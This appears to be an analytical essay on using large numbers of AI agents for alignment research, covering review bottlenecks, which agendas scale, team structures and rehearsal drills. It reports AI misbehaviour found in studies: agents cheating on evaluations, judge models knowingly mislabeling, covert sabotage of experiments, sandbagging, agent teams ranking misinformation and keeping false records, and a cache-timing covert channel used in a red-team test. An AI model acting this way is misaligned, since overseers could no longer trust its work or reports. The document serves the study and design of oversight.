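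A short backlog can also mean that reviewers have started to skim, so the company should track the share of planted flaws they catch as the number of papers grows. If that share stays at 60% while the number of papers doubles, reviewers are keeping up, at least for the kinds of flaws that people know how to plant. If it drops to 30%, reviewers are approving work they would have rejected a month earlier, and the company should reduce the number of results that agents can submit.

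For flaws that nobody planted, two reviewers can check the same papers separately. If they find flaws independently, and all flaws are about equally easy to find,

estimated number of flaws = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both.

If a person finds 20 flaws, an AI reviewer finds 24, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 40 (20 × 24 ÷ 12). Together they found 32, so about 8 remain. Reviewers who share a blind spot find more of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. If 18 flaws were the same, the estimate would be about 27, and the 26 they found would seem to be nearly all of them. The estimate is most useful when the reviewers work in different ways, for instance if one reads the code and the other reruns the experiment.

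Companies could compare whole review systems in advance. Bowkis and colleagues propose having non-experts work with agents on research problems that experts have solved too recently for the agents to know the results. Groups would use different team structures and review methods, and researchers would see which groups reach the correct result most often. Adding a second round, with two or three times as many papers per group, would show which way of reviewing breaks down first.

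## Which alignment agendas would scale and which would stall

A company that is short of reviewers gets the most from its agents on research where mistakes come to light without much reading. Alignment agendas differ a good deal in this respect. Some could keep thousands of agents busy today, while in others the agents would mostly produce papers that nobody knows how to judge. Four questions help to tell them apart:

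- Is there a score that people trust?
- Can many agents work in parallel, without waiting for one another's results?
- Is it clear what the research should find out or build?
- If a result is wrong, will somebody notice before it does harm?

The table gives answers for eleven agendas, based on the evidence from 2025 and 2026. Most of the answers are judgments, and one good benchmark could change a whole row.

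| Agenda | Trusted score | Parallel work | Clear direction | Errors caught safely | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing measured failures by post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Scales |
| Adversarial testing | Yes, for attacks that work | Yes | Yes | Yes, for attacks that work | Scales |
| Monitoring | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Scales |
| Weak-to-strong training | Where correct labels exist | Yes | Yes | Where correct labels exist | Scales, then stalls |
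| Building evaluations | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Scales with human help |
| Models with planted flaws | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Scales with human help |
| Interpretability | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Known methods scale, new ones stall |
| Science of generalization | Partly | Mostly | Partly | On small models | Scales on small models |
| Debate and other scalable oversight | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stalls |
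| Eliciting what a model knows | Only for planted knowledge | Partly | Partly | No | Stalls |
| Mathematical theory | For proofs | Once the problem is precise | No | For proofs | Proofs scale, definitions stall |

### Work that could take on more agents now

Fixing measured failures has the strongest evidence, since the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues reduced all ten failures they worked on. A company may not even need inventive agents to fix a single known failure. Anthropic has released a fixed pipeline called A3, which starts from a safety failure and generates user queries that might provoke similar behavior. It splits these into training, validation and out-of-distribution test sets, then fine-tunes the model. As it does so, it adjusts the mix of new examples and ordinary training data so that the model doesn't lose other skills or start treating harmless requests as dangerous.

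A wrong result here usually means some of the bad behavior remains, and a later test can find it. A fix that makes something else worse is harder to notice. Chen and colleagues mention consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way when the wording or pressure of a prompt changes. If the model already tends to misbehave, this training can reinforce the tendency.

In adversarial testing, agents try to defeat a safeguard, and anyone can check whether they succeeded. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes a test in which OpenAI asked agents on separate virtual machines to exchange secrets without a network connection or a shared writable file. The agents did so by measuring how long the processor took to read data from its cache. Testers only had to check whether the secret had arrived, not judge how good the attack was. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute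 (AISI) introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI has also trained a dedicated red-teaming model, GPT-Red, according to the July 2026 paper highlights from *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

However, a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Agents that find no way through a safeguard may have missed one, and a million failed attacks of one kind are little evidence that an untried kind would fail too. frmsaul lists some forms of adversarial robustness among the problems that are hard to score.

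Monitoring research suits AI agents because much of it consists of trying small variations. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn expected good early returns from changing a monitor's prompt, adjusting its training data or combining several monitors. He thought the biggest obstacle was a shortage of test environments that resemble real use. He suggested building tasks that are complex but let a program check afterwards whether the model misbehaved, for instance by searching a file for a specific string.

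Some of this research is already in use. The January 2026 paper highlights from *AI Safety at the Frontier* report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now screen for jailbreaks with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Only requests the probe flags go on to a more expensive model. If a probe cost a thousandth as much as that model and flagged 2% of requests, the combination would cost about 2.1% as much as running the expensive model on everything.

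Probes can stop working, though, if a model learns to evade them. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, lists such probes among the field's inadequate measurements. Anthropic found that monitoring both a model's reasoning and its output stopped the models of the time from pursuing malicious tasks undetected. A company would have to repeat such tests for each new model.

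### Work that scales only with people involved

Weak-to-strong training meets all four conditions as long as somebody has the correct labels. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than proposing those methods would have. The agenda stalls on the tasks it is meant for, because nobody can supply correct labels for them.

Agents can also write many evaluations. Hobbhahn imagines a "colony of eval agents" that continuously maintains a million complex scenarios. He thinks building evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research in general, so specialized agents might master it at least one model generation earlier. People would still decide which threats to test for until quite late in his plan. Petri's auditor already invents its own scenarios, but someone has to tell it what to look for.

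It is less clear that the resulting scores can be trusted. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* mentions evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power a model gets in deployment, and benchmarks on which models now outperform the experts who grade them.

Errors can also come from the judge. According to the July 2026 paper highlights, judges based on Claude knowingly gave the wrong label up to 86% of the time when the correct one would have trained away behavior they endorsed. The Petri audits in the August study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to run the conversations and to score them. That doesn't make their results wrong, but people should check a sample of any such judge's labels, especially on behavior that the judge's model shares.

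Models with planted flaws are fairly easy to make, and researchers know the right answer because they planted the flaw. They can also produce flaws that look less artificial. *AI Safety at the Frontier*'s paper highlights of November 2025 describe an experiment that gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on its training tasks. Learning to cheat then led to broader misalignment. This result is more worrying than earlier demonstrations, which trained models on openly harmful examples that a developer would probably have filtered out.

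People are still needed to find the flaws. The January 2026 highlights report that pre-deployment audits caught models that committed obvious sabotage, but automated auditors working alone missed subtle cases, so people had to read the transcripts. Agents could therefore plant flaws much faster than anyone could test whether auditors find them.

Interpretability research ranges from routine to very open-ended, and Hobbhahn gives three examples of increasing difficulty. An agent could try different activation functions in a sparse autoencoder, which mostly requires running experiments. It could invent a new way to label the autoencoder's features and compare it with the existing one. Or it could propose a completely new approach to decomposing models. He expects the last to be much harder to automate than a typical capabilities project, because researchers had spent about five years trying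 to figure out how to evaluate such approaches.

frmsaul mentions an existing benchmark, SAEScientist-Bench, which suggests that at least the routine work can now be scored. But scores alone won't reveal that a whole method rests on a mistake. The Seoul workshop's list also includes interpretations that assume the wrong structure, and a thousand agents improving a method with that flaw would only make it better at describing structure that doesn't exist.

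### Why generalization research works best on small models

The science of generalization, which studies how training on one thing changes a model's behavior elsewhere, has recently produced several clear results. Adding made-up documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data reduced misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, according to the January 2026 highlights. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. OpenAI mixed a small share of data on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into an otherwise realistic reinforcement learning run. The model improved on those traits and on dozens of benchmarks outside its training domains.

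Agents could run many experiments like these at once, since each compares a trained model with a baseline on a fixed set of tests. But the company wants to know what will happen in its next model, which doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier studies had not examined whether such effects hold in frontier models, persist after later reasoning training, or appear when a model acts as an agent. Answering these questions requires larger and slower experiments, which makes it harder for a surge of labor to help.

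### Why debate research moved slowly

Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, is one form of scalable oversight. Very strong teams at Google DeepMind have worked on it with access to automation, but Africa reports that progress has been slow because many of the difficulties were hard to anticipate.

One of them was that the members of a jury made correlated errors. If *n* equally reliable jurors make errors with correlation *ρ*, their average verdict carries about as much information as

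*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent jurors. With a correlation of 0.5, a jury of 25 is worth about 1.9 independent jurors, and no jury of any size is worth more than 2. Adding more copies of the same model would therefore have achieved very little.

The researchers also lacked benchmarks and datasets for hill-climbing, so they couldn't quickly tell whether a change to the debate rules had helped. Debaters are hard to train too, because a debate has many turns, each depending on the earlier ones, but only one verdict at the end. If a debater loses, the verdict doesn't show which of its arguments was bad.

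The judge may also pick the wrong winner. If this happens at random in 30% of debates, the average reward signal falls to 40% of its strength (1 − 2 × 0.3), and the debaters need roughly six times as many debates (1 / 0.4²) to learn the same thing. If the judge consistently favors the more confident debater, further debates will just teach both sides to sound confident.

Africa's account is short and second-hand, and it doesn't show how much each difficulty mattered, but it explains why skill and automation were not enough. The teams could have run far more debates without learning which version produced better judgments.

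### A model that knows more than it reports

Suppose a model reviews a program and recognizes a hidden backdoor, but reports that the program looks fine because a human reviewer would think so. The goal of research on eliciting what a model knows is to get it to report the backdoor. Rewarding the model for correct answers to questions that people can check isn't enough, because a model that reports what it knows and one that reports what a careful person would believe answer those questions the same way. Their answers differ only where people are mistaken, and nobody has the correct answers to grade them against in those cases.

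Researchers can plant knowledge in a model and test whether a method finds it. frmsaul says a program can grade such auditing games, as well as challenges that give an agent full access to a model's internals. Agents could do a lot of useful work on these tasks. But planted knowledge, like a planted flaw, may be easier to find than the real kind, so a method could succeed in every game and still miss a real backdoor. That failure would be especially dangerous because people would use the method to decide whether to trust the model's other answers.

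### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematical theory of alignment tries to prove statements about how AI systems learn or behave, and agents have become very good at writing proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate computer checks that also confirmed it. Review capacity is hardly a limit any more for precisely stated mathematics, because nobody has to read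 the whole proof to verify it.

The same methods already help with theory that may matter for alignment. Clark describes how the AI safety startup Resolution had agents formalize a major theorem about the resolution of singularities. The theorem underlies singular learning theory, which relates how a model's error varies with its weights to how the model generalizes. A researcher first worked with agents on two plans, a readable one and a 112-page one that broke the proof into small steps and closely followed the existing literature. An orchestrating agent then assigned other agents to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the work stayed on track.

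The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution has since used the result to extend other parts of the theory, which it hopes will help it shape how models learn.

Alpöge and Resolution both began with a statement that mathematicians had already made precise. Alignment researchers often don't have one. To prove that a model never lies to its developers, for example, someone would have to define a lie in terms of the model's weights and outputs. They could call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says without pressure, as in the example queue entry. But a valid proof using this definition would not rule out a model that tells the same lie in every situation. Lean would not detect this error in the definition, because it only checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions.

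Africa relays an argument that theoretical computer science is likely to move more slowly because the step that turns a real problem into an abstract one is hard to check. One of his own examples is defining what it means for one model to align its successor, precisely enough to write the procedure as pseudocode. The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence that agents could prove theorems about such a procedure, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can define the right one.

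Agents may still help expose weak definitions. Trying to formalize an informal argument tends to reveal unstated assumptions, and agents can do this quickly. A reader could then reject a definition after seeing what follows from it, without having to foresee the problem.

### Two earlier ways of sorting the field

In April 2025, Hobbhahn was most optimistic about automating evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring. He had mixed expectations for interpretability and was least optimistic about scalable oversight, models with planted flaws and the science of deep learning. Scalable oversight seemed to him to be at too early a stage, with progress depending more on conceptual work than on experiments. Research in the other two areas aims at insight, which he considered harder to automate almost by definition.

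His optimism about red-teaming and monitoring has held up well. Fixing measured failures later produced some of the best results. He did not list it separately, although he noted that pipelines for evaluations could also produce training environments. He was probably too pessimistic about parts of his last group. Weak-to-strong supervision, which researchers often count as scalable oversight, became one of the first alignment problems where agents beat a human baseline. Experiments on generalization and planted flaws have also proved quite repeatable, although interpreting them still takes judgment.

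In March 2026, Africa grouped problems into four categories by the kind of thinking they require. This avoids some of the difficulty, because a single field usually contains all four. The table uses interpretability as the main example, and its last column draws on studies from earlier sections.

| Category | Example | Africa's expectation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Train a sparse autoencoder on a given layer with given settings | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months | Agents did all the engineering for two open-ended papers without trouble |
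| B. Open-ended technical work | Work out what a feature inside the model represents | Progress wherever brute force can partly replace intuition | Agents designed strong training methods when they had a score |
| C. Formalization | Decide whether a model's "persona" is a cluster in its internal activity, a hidden factor or something else | About a twofold gain, with no larger change within 18 months | A model reconstructed ideas for benchmarks much less well than ideas for analyses |
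| D. Conceptual and strategic judgment | Combine evidence from internals and behavior to decide how far to trust a model | Probably the last to be automated | Models judged safety proposals less well than researchers did |

Africa's estimate for theory is out of date. He expected well-specified mathematics to lag behind machine learning experiments by 6 to 12 months, based on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which the best model had just risen from about 10% to 37.5% on the hardest problems. Eight months later, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while OpenAI's agents were still failing at most of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received. These are very different achievements, and one proof doesn't show how well models do on average. But there is no longer much reason to expect proving alignment theorems to be slower than running alignment experiments, provided somebody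 has stated the theorems.

His distinction between B and C has held up better. Debate and inventing a training method for sycophancy both look like B in his scheme. The agents had a score for sycophancy and made progress within hours. Categories A to D therefore don't predict readiness well unless we also ask whether a trusted score exists.

### What each stalled agenda needs beforehand

The missing piece is often fairly small. The table gives the cheapest way to supply it that seems worth trying. The costs are based on $150 an hour for researchers, $3 per GPU-hour and $11 per short training run, all in line with the August study. They exclude planning time.

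| Agenda | Missing piece | Cheapest preparation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, weak-to-strong training | A metric for tasks people cannot grade | Experts write 200 questions that they can answer but non-experts cannot judge, at two hours each | $60,000 |
| New interpretability methods | A metric for a useful explanation | Ten researchers each audit two models with planted flaws, one with the new method and one without, for eight hours each | $24,000 |
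| Science of generalization | A metric for predictions | Agents predict the effects of 100 short training runs before seeing the results | $1,100 |
| Eliciting what a model knows | A safe test | Teach facts to 20 small models in different ways, and check whether a method tuned on some ways works on the others | $3,000 |
| Mathematical theory | A concept | Researchers agree on 50 cases that any definition of deception has to classify correctly | $15,000 |
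| Evaluations, models with planted flaws | Reviewers | Five people spend a week practicing on transcripts with subtle sabotage | $30,000 |

All of this would cost about $133,000, slightly less than Resolution spent on its theorem. Some of it would fail on the first attempt, so a company should expect to pay more. The questions in the first row follow a proposal by Bowkis and colleagues.

The 50 cases for mathematical theory would work similarly. They might include an honest model that is more careful in formal settings and a model that deceives by omission. Agents could then propose thousands of definitions and discard any that misclassified a case. This would turn part of formalization into a scored task. The cases could not cover situations nobody had thought of, so people would still have to choose among the remaining definitions.

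The small runs would only show which agents predict generalization well in small models. A company could ask the best agents to predict the results of a few larger runs it was already planning, which would cost almost nothing extra.

### How the sorting could lead research astray

A company that followed the first table literally would send nearly all its agents to work with good scores. Problems without scores could still pose most of the danger. Suppose measurable failures carry a 4% risk of disaster and the rest carry a 16% risk. If the two are independent, the total is

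1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 19.4%.

Eliminating every measurable failure would lower the total risk to 16%, so after a successful year the company would have improved on ten metrics but still have most of its original risk. Halving the risk from failures it can't measure would lower the total to 11.7%, more than twice the improvement.

The numbers are invented, but critics have raised much the same concern. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post warns that people who automate empirical alignment research without its theoretical and philosophical foundations will probably set off recursive self-improvement before they have a framework that could hold up to superintelligence. The commenter thinks automated interpretability is especially likely to cause this, despite its benefits. Another commenter wants more questions about what is good whose answers people can reliably check, such as theorems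 or manageable formalization challenges.

Leike is more favorable to measurable work in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. He thinks they can understand what it is doing because it works in their own field. If he is right, better scores on known failures might help a lot, but deciding whether a model deserves this much trust is one of the tasks without a score.

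Importance alone is also a poor guide to what agents should work on. In the example, suppose agents could eliminate the measurable risk but could reduce the other only from 16% to 14.4%, because nobody could tell them what counts as progress. Eliminating the measurable risk would lower the total by 3.4 percentage points, while reducing the other would lower it by 1.5. It would then make sense to give agents the measurable work and have researchers develop the missing metrics, concepts and tests, since each of these would let agents start on a more important problem.

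The ratings could also fall. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Many scores that look trustworthy today depend on this. If the next model's misalignment were harder to catch, monitoring and the fixing of measured failures could drop from the top of the table to the middle, and the company would find out only if it retested its scores on models with subtler planted flaws.

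## How a research team would organize its work during the surge

A company that knows which projects suit agents still has to decide who assigns the work, who judges it and who can stop it. The leading AI companies have published general plans for using AI in safety research, and in 2026 they described some of what they actually do.

### What the companies have published

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a larger role as those systems improve.

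Anthropic has published a good deal about alignment research, including work on agents that look for hidden goals in models, build safety evaluations and fix failures. Automated auditing is the most clearly operational part, since Anthropic uses it on its production models. The teams of research agents in April and August were experiments. Anthropic also found in March 2025 that models could deliberately spoil experiments and research decisions without simple monitors detecting it. In June 2026 it published a way to test whether training prevents such sabotage in alignment research.

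OpenAI's published figures and Google DeepMind's October figures cover AI research in general, so they don't show how much of the agents' work is on alignment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system already in use, in which activation probes run at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

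When Cotra gave her interview in October 2025, no company had committed to using a specific share of its AI labor for safety, and OpenAI's posts of August and September 2026 don't specify a share either. The August post says that safety and alignment work will move first to the company's new, more secure research environments, but that work could move first and still get only 1% of the computing power.

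Cotra thinks a legal requirement would be difficult because regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research. If the companies agreed among themselves to use half their computing power for safety research, they would probably face antitrust problems. She would like them to at least report how much of their human labor, AI labor and fine-tuning goes to safety.

A safety team's share of a company's agents matters more than the number it has, because the total is growing so quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures usage by its price. If usage kept doubling at that monthly rate, it would grow about eightfold in 90 days. A safety team that kept 100 agents while the company went from 1,000 to 8,000 would fall from 10% of the labor to about 1%.

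### What changes when researchers direct many agents

In OpenAI's September data, most of the output from researchers' agents was for code, troubleshooting and monitoring training runs, and very little was for high-level planning. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

Agents still need a lot of help with longer tasks. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A thousand agents working around the clock on six-hour tasks would complete 4,000 a day. If half of these needed one five-minute intervention, people would spend about 167 hours a day intervening, but a team of twelve working eight hours each has only 96.

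A small team therefore can't supervise 1,000 agents the way a researcher supervises four. Agents would have to lead the projects, and researchers would answer their requests for decisions instead of writing instructions for each task. This works only if everyone knows who makes which decisions. The table shows one way to divide them.

| Decision | Who makes it | What agents can do |
|---|---|---|
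| Which problem to work on | The problem owner | Suggest problems and survey earlier work |
| What counts as success | The metric owner, who is a different person | Search for ways to cheat |
| How much computing power a project gets | The team lead, once a week | Ask for more and show early results |
| Whether a result is sound | A reviewer who set neither the problem nor the metric | Screen papers and repeat experiments |
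| Whether to stop | Anyone on the team | Stop their own work and raise an alarm |
| Whether to restart | The team lead and one reviewer together | Supply logs |

The problem owner and the metric owner should be different people, because a problem owner whose project is failing has a reason to loosen the definition of success.

OpenAI's rule for serious alarms is a good model for the right to stop work. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Nobody has to prove something is wrong before stopping the work, which helps when the person on duty is junior or the project is popular.

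### Teams of agents can lose sight of the goal

Factories became more productive by splitting a craftsman's work into specialized steps, and a company might organize its agents the same way. An Anthropic study suggests this can go wrong even when each agent would behave well alone.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten of the tasks, the team was a simulated consultancy writing a proposal for a client, and its agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and emailed one another. In the other two, a project manager split a programming job among several coders. The single agents ran on the same model as the teams, and for the consultancy tasks their instructions listed the team's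 roles and asked them to simulate its discussions.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic trains Claude on. In one scenario, a bank wanted to earn more from loans, and its most profitable customers were poorer households that refinanced often or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, according to Shen and colleagues' summary of the study. The team proposed finding such customers by zip code and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

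Refusals explain only part of the gap between single agents and teams. Across the ten consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and the gap was 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out every refusal. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source gave the single agents 0.72 out of 1 and the teams 0.38. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

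The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that agents with narrow tasks didn't consider the ethics of the whole project. One programming task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation. In one run, an agent wrote in the team's documentation that the system would minimize misinformation, but another agent wrote code that ranked misinformation higher. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% when a single agent did the task.

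The second problem is that objections got lost. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email received no answer, and the other agents then stopped emailing them. In the programming team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

Changing the consultancy's structure made little difference across 90 versions, but using a newer model helped on most tasks. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

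| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Treatment decisions in intensive care | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, so current models may do much better. But given the news result, a company can't assume so without testing its own teams.

These were business tasks, but research has similar conflicts. One agent might be assigned to raise a score, another to write the paper, and a third to check that the code runs. Together they could unintentionally produce a misleading result because nobody was assigned to check whether the score was still meaningful.

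*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* suggests that self-organizing teams of models, unlike human teams, fail to make full use of their best member. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated organization that drifted into keeping false records, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The post speculates that assigning one agent to track the overall state might help.

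The safest way to divide research is probably to give each agent a whole attempt at the problem instead of one step, as Chen and colleagues did in August. If a project is too large for that, each task description should repeat the overall goal and the rules, and a fresh agent should check the finished work against both. Any agent's objection should go straight to a person, so that other agents can't ignore it.

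### An illustration: 12 people and 1,000 agents for 90 days

In this invented example, a company gives 12 alignment researchers 1,000 agents for 90 days. The agents work 168,000 hours a week, and the researchers work 480. The agents cost about $15 million at $7 an hour, the earlier estimate for agents that train small models. The researchers cost about $930,000 at $150 an hour. The team plans around the researchers' hours, which are much scarcer, and accepts that some agents will be idle.

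| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Reviewing finished projects | 200 |
| Building and repairing metrics and hidden tests | 100 |
| Choosing problems and writing queue entries | 60 |
| Answering agents and handling alarms | 50 |
| Meetings and the decision record | 50 |
| Planting flaws to test the reviewers | 20 |

Each project takes 20 hours to review, so 200 hours a week is enough for ten projects. The team starts ten projects a week and runs each for two weeks, so about 20 are under way at once. Each project has 30 agents, split into six groups of five that can't see one another's results. Of the remaining 400 agents, 200 screen papers and repeat experiments, 100 try to cheat on the metrics, and 100 stay in reserve.

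The first week produces no research:

1. On Monday, the lead assigns the decisions in the table above, and the team practices stopping every agent.
2. On Tuesday, 50 agents repeat an experiment with a known result, which shows whether the machines and scoring work.
3. On Wednesday and Thursday, 100 agents try to cheat on the first ten metrics, and the metric owners repair what they find.
4. On Friday, the reviewers read papers with planted flaws, to see how many they catch before the real work arrives.
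5. Over the weekend, agents run small trials of the first ten projects.

From then on, the lead starts new projects and divides the computing power every Monday. People review from Tuesday to Thursday. On Friday they learn which planted flaws they missed, update the decision record and repair shared code. The repairs are easy to postpone, but interviews and simulations by researchers at the McCombs School of Business suggest that shortcuts in AI-written code can cancel much of the early productivity gains on long projects.

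The team schedules projects after the ones they depend on. In weeks 2 and 3, 20 projects test whether the agents are sandbagging or covering for one another, and improve the monitors that watch them. In weeks 4 to 7, 40 projects fix measured failures and attack safeguards, the work with the most reliable scores. Meanwhile, people build tests for harder problems, such as predicting how training generalizes, and agents work on those problems in 30 projects during weeks 8 to 10. No new projects start after week 10. Agents try to reproduce the best results on larger models while people finish their reviews, and the team spends the last six days preparing its conclusions for the company's managers.

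A project stops after three days if none of its six teams has beaten the baseline by more than the noise. Otherwise it ends after two weeks, and goes to a reviewer if at least three teams pass a hidden test. If a useless idea gave each team an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one team would pass 26% of the time, but three or more would pass only 0.2% of the time. Requiring three passes would also reject about a third of the ideas that give each team a 50% chance, so when only one or two teams pass, other agents try to repeat the result before anyone drops the idea. All six teams could still exploit the same flaw in a metric, so a reviewer has to check for that.

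The lead also needs a rule for the whole program. If the reviewers' catch rate falls below 40%, or the agents fail a sandbagging test, no new projects start until the team understands why.

Managers deciding whether to deploy a model won't read 90 papers. For each result, they get a short record like this one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A deception detector catches 61% of lies in two new model families, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. |
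| Evidence | Four of six teams passed the hidden test, after about 2,900 attempts in total. |
| Shared assumptions | A lie is an answer that changes under pressure. Three other projects use this definition. |
| Review | One person, 22 hours. Reviewers caught six of the last ten planted flaws. |
| Disagreement | One agent objected that the detector may partly recognize pressure. The reviewer could not rule this out. |
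| Recommended use | A first alarm on new models. It is not evidence that a model is honest. |
| What would change this | The detector misses more than half of the lies in the next model. |

The team also records which projects it stopped and why. Otherwise managers would see only successes and overestimate how much the agents can do.

### Rehearsing on current models

A team can try all of this before a surge. A five-day drill with 100 agents would cost about $84,000 for the agents and $72,000 for 12 people. By comparison, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

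The drill should measure:

- how long the first result takes to pass review
- how many agent-hours go to waiting for machines or decisions
- what share of planted flaws the reviewers catch, and whether any reach the decision record
- whether an objection from one agent reaches a person
- how long the team needs to stop every agent and to restart the work safely
- whether managers who read only the record reach the same decision as people who read the full papers

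In a failed drill, 70 of the 100 agents might be waiting by Wednesday for someone to answer a question. The reviewers might approve 12 papers in an afternoon, including three with planted flaws. When an alarm goes off, the team might spend two hours finding out who is allowed to stop the project. None of these problems would be hard to fix, but each could delay a real program by days or lead it to a wrong conclusion.

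Ordinary use can also work as a rehearsal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

A small drill may not reveal how a large group behaves. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse their preferences, and that these effects change in unexpected ways as the group grows. Repeating the drill with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would be sensible. One day with 1,000 agents would cost about $168,000.

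### What medical trials in 2020 can teach

Medical researchers expanded their work quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on March 19, 2020, and announced 89 days later that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. More than 175 hospitals used one simple protocol and counted the same outcome, so data from every new hospital helped answer the same question.

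Many other trials added little. Two officials at the US Food and Drug Administration later estimated that only about 5% of the groups of patients in COVID-19 treatment trials were in randomized studies large enough to be useful. Agents could waste a surge in the same way if each chose its own question and metric.

The vaccine trials depended heavily on earlier work. Scientists studying MERS, a related disease, had learned how to stabilize the protein that the vaccines would use, and American trials recruited through networks built for HIV research. Companies also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This risked money but not safety, because regulators still waited for the results. An alignment team could similarly prepare to use a method while reviewers are still checking it, as long as nobody relies on it until the review is finished.

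The vaccine makers gave up some control over their results by fixing the main analysis in advance and letting an independent board see the data first. When a volunteer in AstraZeneca's trial became seriously ill in September 2020, the company paused the trial worldwide. The British part resumed within a week, but the American part took more than six weeks. An AI company could copy this by having people outside the research team hold the hidden tests and decide when a stopped program may resume.

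Alignment is harder to measure than a vaccine's effects, which limits the comparison. Vaccine researchers could count illnesses and deaths, and observing the virus didn't change its behavior. A model may behave better when it detects a test, and for some alignment problems nobody agrees on what to count. Adding volunteers also gave the trials more independent evidence, while 1,000 copies of one model may repeat the same mistake. And a regulator can withdraw a harmful vaccine, but a company may be unable to withdraw a model that has escaped its control.
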